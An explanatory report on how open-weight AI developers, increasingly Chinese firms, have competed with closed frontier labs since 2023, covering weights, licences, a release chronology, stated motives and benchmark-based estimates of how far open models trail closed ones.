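# Competition between open-weight AI developers and closed frontier labs since 2023

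## What open and closed models are, and who sells them

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on computers that they or their partners control, and charge customers to use them. Other developers, now mostly Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish models as files that anyone can download and run. The two groups have competed since 2023, and the distinction between them is less clear than the words "open" and "closed" suggest.

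### Weights, training and inference

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

The developer sets these numbers by training the model. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next piece with the piece that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training on narrower tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, usually comes afterwards. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research that over a hundred experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished weights costs almost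 nothing.

Inference means running a trained model. The software splits a request into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It runs them through the weights to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Every token takes computing time, so sellers bill by the token. In July 2026 Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to Willison. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs about 1.35 cents. Output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time but can process input tokens in parallel.

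Many recent models reduce computation with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the parameters for each token. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced in September, has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion of them on input and 16 billion on output. Whoever runs such a model must still store all the parameters.

Most customers use models that another company runs, either through a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model and receive its output. Outsiders can use a closed model only through such a service. With an open-weight model, customers can also download the weights, run the model on their own machines, keep their data there, and train the model further for their own purposes, which is called fine-tuning.

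### From fully closed to fully open source

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they cannot interact with the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application or interface | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
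| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model as well, without receiving its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all three, within limits that the licence sets | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download, use, change and share all three freely | OLMo (Ai2) |

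OLMo is in the last row because Nathan Lambert, who helped build it, describes it in *Open Language Models* (2026) as open in weights, data and code.

The first four levels are closed models. From the fifth level on, a model is open-weight, whatever else its developer withholds. "Open source" is a narrower term, although companies and journalists often use it for anything downloadable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the label, used this way, overstates how much outsiders can see, because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data.

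The best-known definition of open-source AI, the narrower term, comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also approves software licences as open source. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the parameters and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. It must also describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must fully explain what the data were and how the developer obtained, selected and labelled them, and list where to find any data that are public or available from third parties, even for a fee.

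The developer need not publish every raw document. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* speaks of "all legally shareable data", which leaves room for a model trained on, say, confidential medical records. Even so, the data requirement is where prominent models fail. In August 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of the sixteen supplied the required data information. (The criteria that Mozilla prints beside this result are the Initiative's older ten points for ordinary software, which say nothing about training data. The finding concerns the newer definition.)

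Five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

Fully documented models come mostly from research groups and public projects. Lambert names Pythia and SmolLM besides OLMo, and Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Such models are not typical, and disclosure of training data has become rarer among the models people download.

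Some models are hard to classify. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, list BLOOM as open-source AI, whereas Bengio and colleagues put it among models with use restrictions. Such restrictions are hard to reconcile with a freedom to use the system for any purpose. The European Open Source AI Index grades data, weights, code, documentation and licences separately, which is probably more informative than a single verdict.

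### What a licence permits

Two models in the same row of the table can come with very different permissions. DeepSeek published the October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, a short text long used for ordinary software. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, sell and redistribute the model, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A competitor could therefore charge customers by the token to use the model without paying DeepSeek.

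The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* begins with nearly the same grant, then adds conditions for larger businesses. The main condition applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in combined revenue, from all sources, over any twelve consecutive months. The blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

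A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use, so a bank can run K3 for its own analysts without any obligation to Moonshot AI. A mid-sized cloud company that wants to sell K3's output by the token has to negotiate with Moonshot AI first.

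These terms are stricter than those of K2, the 2025 predecessor, which Willison notes had only the branding rule. He also credits the company with calling K3 "open weight", never "open source". The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a later model, also lists a custom licence. Other developers have added conditions too. Lambert lists acceptable-use policies from Meta and MiniMax, and a licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that requires a security review of companies above a $10 billion threshold.

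It is uncertain how far such conditions bind anyone. Much of this has never been tested in court, and Lambert remarks that the branding rules have largely failed to take hold. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright lose their legal basis. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. The conditions probably weigh most on large, visible companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, which are also the companies the $20 million rule targets.

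### The chain from developer to user

Up to three businesses can stand between a model's developer and the person who types a question into it. An inference provider holds the weights on its own computers and sells the output. Developers usually do this for their own models, and outside firms also do it for open-weight models. A routing service such as OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026, may then pass a customer's requests on to many models and providers. Finally, an application maker builds a product, such as a coding assistant, on top of one or more models.

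A single company can fill several of these roles. DeepSeek trains models, sells access to them through its own API and offers a chatbot. Separate products, such as the coding tool OpenCode, also build on its models. The K3 licence distinguishes between the same roles. Its $20 million rule exempts firms that only relay requests and firms that embed the model in a finished product, but covers inference providers, which compete most directly with Moonshot AI's own API.

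Of 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open in some form, though this figure counts obscure and popular models equally. With rare exceptions, the largest and strongest open-weight models were Chinese. American ones tended to be smaller. Some companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and Google publishes Gemma, but their main business is closed models, including their flagships. Developers' motives for releasing open weights vary, from selling hardware to winning cloud customers.

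Open and closed models differ commercially in who can sell them. The developer of a closed model decides which companies may offer it and on what terms. A customer who dislikes the price can switch to a different model, which may require retesting, but cannot buy the same one from an independent seller. When a model's weights are public and its licence allows it, any firm with suitable hardware can offer the model and compete with the developer on price, speed and reliability. With enough sellers, the price should settle near the cost of inference, leaving little to recover the cost of training.

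Markets do not always work that way. When Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, OpenRouter already listed the model from seven providers, and Willison found that most charged the same price as Moonshot AI. One possible reason is that the licence requires most large hosts to make a deal with Moonshot AI. Another is that this was the first day, and providers had not yet had time to undercut each other. From 16 July until the weights were published, K3 had been available only on Moonshot AI's own platform, so it was in practice a closed model.

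Companies that sell access to an open-weight model as a service can set stricter terms than those attached to the download. Databricks, a data-software company, offers Kimi models but forbids its customers to use the models' output to build or train competing systems. This rules out distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

Public weights also mean that customers can keep using a model after its developer withdraws it. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro on its API and would send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash. Customers of a closed model have to accept such a change or leave. V4-Pro's weights were already public, so a customer who had built a product around its behaviour could look for another host or run it in-house.

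### Access, pace of innovation and concentration

The rivalry affects people outside these companies in three ways. The first is access, meaning who can use a model of a given capability, at what cost and on what terms. Access requires more than permission. Anyone may download K3, but few people own machines that can run a 1.56-terabyte model, and everyone else's access still depends on a provider's price.

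Innovation has two components, and one can speed up without the other. The first is growth in the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached. The second is the rate at which people turn existing models into new research, products and derivatives, which are models made by further training or adapting a published one. Publishing weights helps people build on existing models. Its effect on the frontier is harder to predict, because competition may spur the leading developers or may reduce the revenue that funds their next model.

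Concentration of capability is the degree to which a few organisations control the building and supply of the most capable models. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one firm's share, written as a fraction. A single seller gives an index of 1, and seven equal sellers give 7 × (1/7)², or about 0.14. The index depends heavily on which market is measured. If the seven providers of K3 had split its traffic equally, the index for the supply of K3 would have been about 0.14, even though all seven were selling the work of one developer.

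## Release records: which developers opened or closed their models, 2023 to 2026

The group of developers publishing leading open-weight models has changed almost completely since 2023. Lambert's timeline of key releases has eighteen entries between February 2023 and August 2026. Meta and the French company Mistral AI published the four from 2023. Chinese companies published two of the four from 2024, five of the six from 2025 and all four from 2026. American companies began publishing leading open-weight models again in the autumn of 2026. The table extends the timeline to December 2026, leaves out a few entries, and adds models whose developers kept the weights private.

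| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | For approved researchers; leak on 3 March |
| 18 Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Open |
| Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) | Open |
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral AI | Open |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) | Open |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open |
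| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta | Open |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | Open, except the later Qwen3-Max |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open |
| Jul 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai (China) | Open |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Open |
| 12 Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | Open |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | Closed |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open from 27 July |
| 18 Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open, with a custom licence |
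| 15 Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | Open, with a custom licence |
| Oct 2026 | Beam | Reflection (US) | Announced before the weights were out |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Open from late October |
| 23 Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open from 4 November |
| Nov 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open |

### Meta and Mistral, 2023 and 2024

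The economist Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish code, and that it released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a weaker version, because it was worried about uses such as influence campaigns. From GPT-3 on, it withheld the weights. Some observers noticed that the secrecy began at about the time the models became commercially valuable, so the timing is consistent with either safety or commercial motives.

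Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as part of the company's "commitment to open science" and argued that smaller models would help researchers who lack large computing facilities. However, researchers had to apply for access, and CyberScoop reported that Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

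The restriction lasted a week, until somebody posted a download link for the model on the message board 4chan on 3 March. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, this was the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public. *Runaway LLaMA*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that users copied the files to GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, and that Meta filed takedown requests. By then the copies had spread too widely to recall, and developers were soon building variants of the model.

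On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The timing suggests that the leak of its previous model prompted this decision, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason. In a Facebook post quoted by Fortune (2024), he argued that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" because more developers could build with the technology.

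Mistral AI, a Paris start-up with two founders who had worked on LLaMA at Meta, released Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral in December, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Many people who download models first encountered the mixture-of-experts design through Mixtral. In February 2024, less than a year after its founding, the company offered its new flagship, Mistral Large, only as a service, while the smaller Mistral 7B and Mixtral remained open.

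In July 2024, Meta opened its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg's main claim in an accompanying letter was that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads the benefits of AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He also argued that giving Llama away did not cut into Meta's revenue as it would for a closed provider, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models.

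According to Time, Zuckerberg responded to critics worried about misuse by saying that governments and large institutions with more computing power could use their own AI to police less sophisticated actors. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama. Zuckerberg had also said on a podcast that year that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish a model.

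### Chinese developers overtake Meta

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 in December. R1, a reasoning model, followed in January 2025 under the MIT licence. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps before answering. OpenAI had sold one since September 2024 but hid most of the steps from customers. R1 became famous well outside the industry, partly because of its low reported training cost and the fall in technology shares after its release.

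Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Llama family had a "middling reaction" from users and on independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Machine Herald (2026), an automatically written news site, cites Fortune for the charge that Meta had raised its benchmark scores with specialised versions of the model that it never released. This is weak evidence for the details of the charge, but the reaction to the family as a whole is better attested. Meta published no further Llama flagship.

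Chinese companies filled the gap within months. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released its Qwen3 family in April 2025, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released M1 in June. In July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, released GLM-4.5. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every open model to attract wide attention in the twelve months to February 2026 had come from China, whereas nearly all had previously been Llama models.

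OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 and the only American entry in Lambert's timeline for that year. Months earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had said in an online Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

By early 2026, more developers were releasing open-weight models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten main releases from the three weeks between 27 January and 17 February 2026. Eight came from Chinese developers, including some that had played little part before, such as StepFun and Ant Group. The other two were Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee AI, and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model that the Canadian company Cohere released for non-commercial use only. The base version of Trinity Large performed about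 as well as that of GLM-4.5, which was by then half a year old.

Z.ai released GLM-5 in the same three weeks. It had 744 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, and Raschka thought it appeared to match the leading closed models on benchmarks. Z.ai followed it with GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Moonshot AI's K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43 times as many as the 65 billion in the largest LLaMA of 2023.

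Chinese labs borrow heavily from each other. According to Raschka, Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3's design, and GLM-5 adopted two of DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts. Lambert thinks open sharing lets Chinese labs converge on new standards faster than American ones, whose staff share secrets informally with friends at other companies. If he is right, the shift of open releases to China changed whose designs other developers could study. In Europe, Mistral AI used the V3 architecture for Mistral Large 3.

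### Meta closes its models, then opens some again

Zuckerberg signalled Meta's retreat from open releases in a July 2025 essay on "personal superintelligence". He promised to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but added that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". By then, Meta had begun to rebuild its AI work in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

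That division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without its weights. Meta described it as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and offered outside access only to selected partners, through a private preview (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer can buy. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

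Commentators doubted that hope. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the "more candid reading" of the decision was competitive, since a company that opens its models gives away its technical ideas while rivals are trying to close the gap. Whatever the motive, developers who had built on Llama could keep the models they had but could no longer count on better ones from the same source. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* regretted the departure of "the leading U.S. champion of open weights".

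Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta changed course again and published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of a version of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks". Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that, with the new division running, Meta would "resume releasing some open source models". Meta also gave its independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

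Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that offered it through an API on the first day. The announcement also says Meta added extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks.

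Meta had opened its largest model in 2024, but in 2026 it opened an older one, Muse Spark Open, and sold access to its best. A few days before Muse Spark Open, it had launched a stronger family, Muse Wonder, without releasing the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) adds that Muse Spark Open was most likely a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2, although Meta already had a version 1.3.

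The licence is restrictive too. It resembles K3's, with a branding rule and a $20 million revenue threshold, and adds an acceptable-use policy. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train on that output. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### American and European releases in late 2026

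Muse Spark Open was part of a wider American return to open models. In the same week, the American start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Reflection began in 2024 with autonomous coding agents and turned to open models in 2025. Lambert estimated that without these two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Even with them, the strongest open models remained Chinese. He described the American models as "behind but relevant", whereas earlier ones had mostly been irrelevant to customers who need top performance.

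Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 4 at about the same time. Neither its weights nor Beam's were available on 17 October, so Meta had published weights before both companies. Mistral AI released its weights later that month, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The company had also published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

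Amazon released Ergo with open weights on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Two days later, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Unlike Reflection or Arcee, Amazon runs one of the largest cloud businesses and can earn money from computing capacity whichever model its customers choose.

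By December 2026, American buyers who wanted to avoid Chinese models had several current options, compared with Arcee, gpt-oss and a few smaller families in the spring. It is uncertain whether the supply will last. Meta had already reversed its position on open models twice, Reflection had only just announced its first model, and Amazon had released Ergo less than a week earlier.

### Withheld weights, delays and tighter licences in China

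Chinese developers have also kept some models closed. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen3-Max, the trillion-parameter top model of its 2025 family. In February 2026 it did publish the weights of Qwen3.5, a smaller model that, according to Raschka, beat Qwen3-Max on every benchmark that Alibaba showed. The closed model's advantage over Alibaba's own open models had lasted less than half a year. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and again withheld the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

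Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights after a short delay. It sold K3 through its own platform for eleven days before publishing the weights. It did the same for twelve days with K3.1 Pro, after removing hacking material from that model's training. Such a delay gives the developer a short monopoly on its model and probably helps it sign agreements with hosting companies. It also complicates any count of open models. In its ranking of the top ten models on 1 September 2026, Mozilla had to use a separate category for weights that a developer had promised but not yet released.

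Some developers have also tightened their licences. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, but released GLM-5.3 two months later under a custom licence that includes the security review for very large companies. Moonshot AI made a similar change between K2 and K3, and MiniMax requires companies with revenue above $20 million a year to have a separate agreement for its M3 model. These companies now expect other firms to make money from their models and want a share of it. Google, however, loosened its terms. It could remotely restrict use of the first three Gemma generations, but it released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence.

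### Publicly funded models

Some developers do not need to earn money from their models. A Swiss consortium of the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Several hundred volunteer researchers trained an earlier model, BLOOM, with public computing time in France and released it in July 2022. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million in 2025 to Ai2, the nonprofit institute that develops OLMo.

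Apertus is far smaller than K3 or Muse Spark Open and is unsuited to the hardest programming work. Its value is that outsiders can inspect its training data, and a government that uses it does not depend on decisions made in California or Beijing. Lambert expects more countries to follow, since open models are probably the only way for most of them to get a foothold in what governments call sovereign AI. India's government chose a private company, Sarvam, in 2025 to build a national model, and Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026.

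Another motive is to support small languages. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, so the project is deliberately less open, in the formal sense, than Apertus.

### Stated reasons, motives and use

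American companies have given several reasons for opening their models, and their emphasis has shifted over time. Meta cited science in 2023, innovation and the spread of power in 2024, and the spread of power and national competition in 2026. Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. According to Fortune (August 2026), he also presented American open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. He defended distillation, which the Trump administration has vowed to stop Chinese companies from using on American models. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". OpenAI's case for gpt-oss likewise cited wide access and the benefit of American open models.

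In its September 2023 launch statement, the European company Mistral AI said it wanted to offer an alternative to an emerging oligopoly in AI. It said from the start that it would sell proprietary models alongside its open ones, so releasing the proprietary Mistral Large did not break its promises, although some users thought it did.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best-known Chinese explanation for releasing open models in a 2024 interview with 36Kr. He said that a closed model gives only temporary protection against competitors, that a company's lasting advantage is its team, and that publishing work earns respect and attracts talented people. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has given a more commercial reason, that open models bring business to the company's cloud. Neither man presented openness mainly as a service to the Chinese state, though the government may still have encouraged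 it.

Meta's history is a reason for caution about such statements. Zuckerberg warned against concentrated power in 2024 and again in August 2026, but in between Meta released a model that was more closed than its rivals' models. His argument stayed the same while the policy changed, so something else must have influenced the policy. It may have been revenue, since in 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta did not sell access to models, but by 2026 the company had its own API to protect. It may also have been safety, which Meta cited in 2025. The release dates are compatible with both explanations.

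OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and, since 2026, Meta keep their strongest models closed and open weaker or older ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which have fewer other businesses to rely on, open their flagship models. This is a little surprising, because a company that depends on its models would seem to have more to lose by giving them away. Any one company's motive is harder to establish than this pattern, but a start-up without a famous name or a large sales force may gain more from the attention.

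Lists of releases also depend on who compiles them. Björkegren's sample of 47 models, which ends in August 2025, excludes Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax because Björkegren considered their releases for English-speaking audiences minor. That was reasonable for a study of American financial markets, but Lambert's timeline lists key releases from all three companies in June and July 2025.

A prominent release also doesn't mean that people use the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its fame, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 plainly belongs in this chronology more for its influence than for its sales. Most open models have neither influence nor sales. Lambert, who builds open models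 himself, thinks the chance that anyone will try a new one even once falls every month, and he expects many small and mid-sized developers to retreat to a niche or find another business.

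## Benchmark comparisons: how far open models trail

Researchers compare open and closed models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scored answers, because release dates alone are a poor guide to capability. Estimates published in 2026 put the best open models two to ten months behind closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in which benchmarks researchers choose and how they measure the lag.

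### Lag in months and gap in points

The usual measure is the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it:

lag = t_open − t_closed(s)

Here s is the open model's score, t_open is the day its weights became public, and t_closed(s) is the first day any publicly available closed model had scored s or higher. The gap in points is the best closed score minus the best open score on a given day.

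Raschka calculated how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

The length of the lag depends on which start and end dates are used. Moonshot AI had been selling K3.1 Pro on its own platform since 23 October, so customers who only wanted API access could use it 52 days after Fable 5.1. If the lag is instead counted to the present, it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It was also 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models that day with 368.

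Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when its weights were released in July 2024. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Averaging the lag over every calendar day normally gives a higher figure than measuring it only on release days, even with identical scores. If closed models start improving faster and the lag in days stays the same, the gap in benchmark points grows.

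### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track the lag for long. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the top models all score too high for the test to separate them. Epoch therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped write, but Epoch's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

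The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose some models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one. Their results show how much harder the new one is, and this puts models that took only one of the two on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

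expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^0.43), or 39%, on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point increase in ECI therefore raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a plain average of benchmark scores can mislead.

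Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and no information about who made a model or when. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain at the index's launch corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

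Epoch's index has two weaknesses that matter for open models. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, so some new releases enter late or never. Epoch also admits that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overrate their models. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of developers publishing only their best scores but doesn't correct for models trained on tasks that resemble the test.

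### Epoch's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely between models. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

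Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, since four is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed how it averaged.

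The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly resampled scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. This stricter rule is closer to the formula above.

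Epoch's scores are uncertain, which explains the tolerance. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model released in April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2. Kimi's range is wider than the average gap Epoch was trying to measure, although comparisons of two models within each refit are more precise than their separate ranges suggest.

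In a separate comparison by country, using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the time of the analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then about eight months old.

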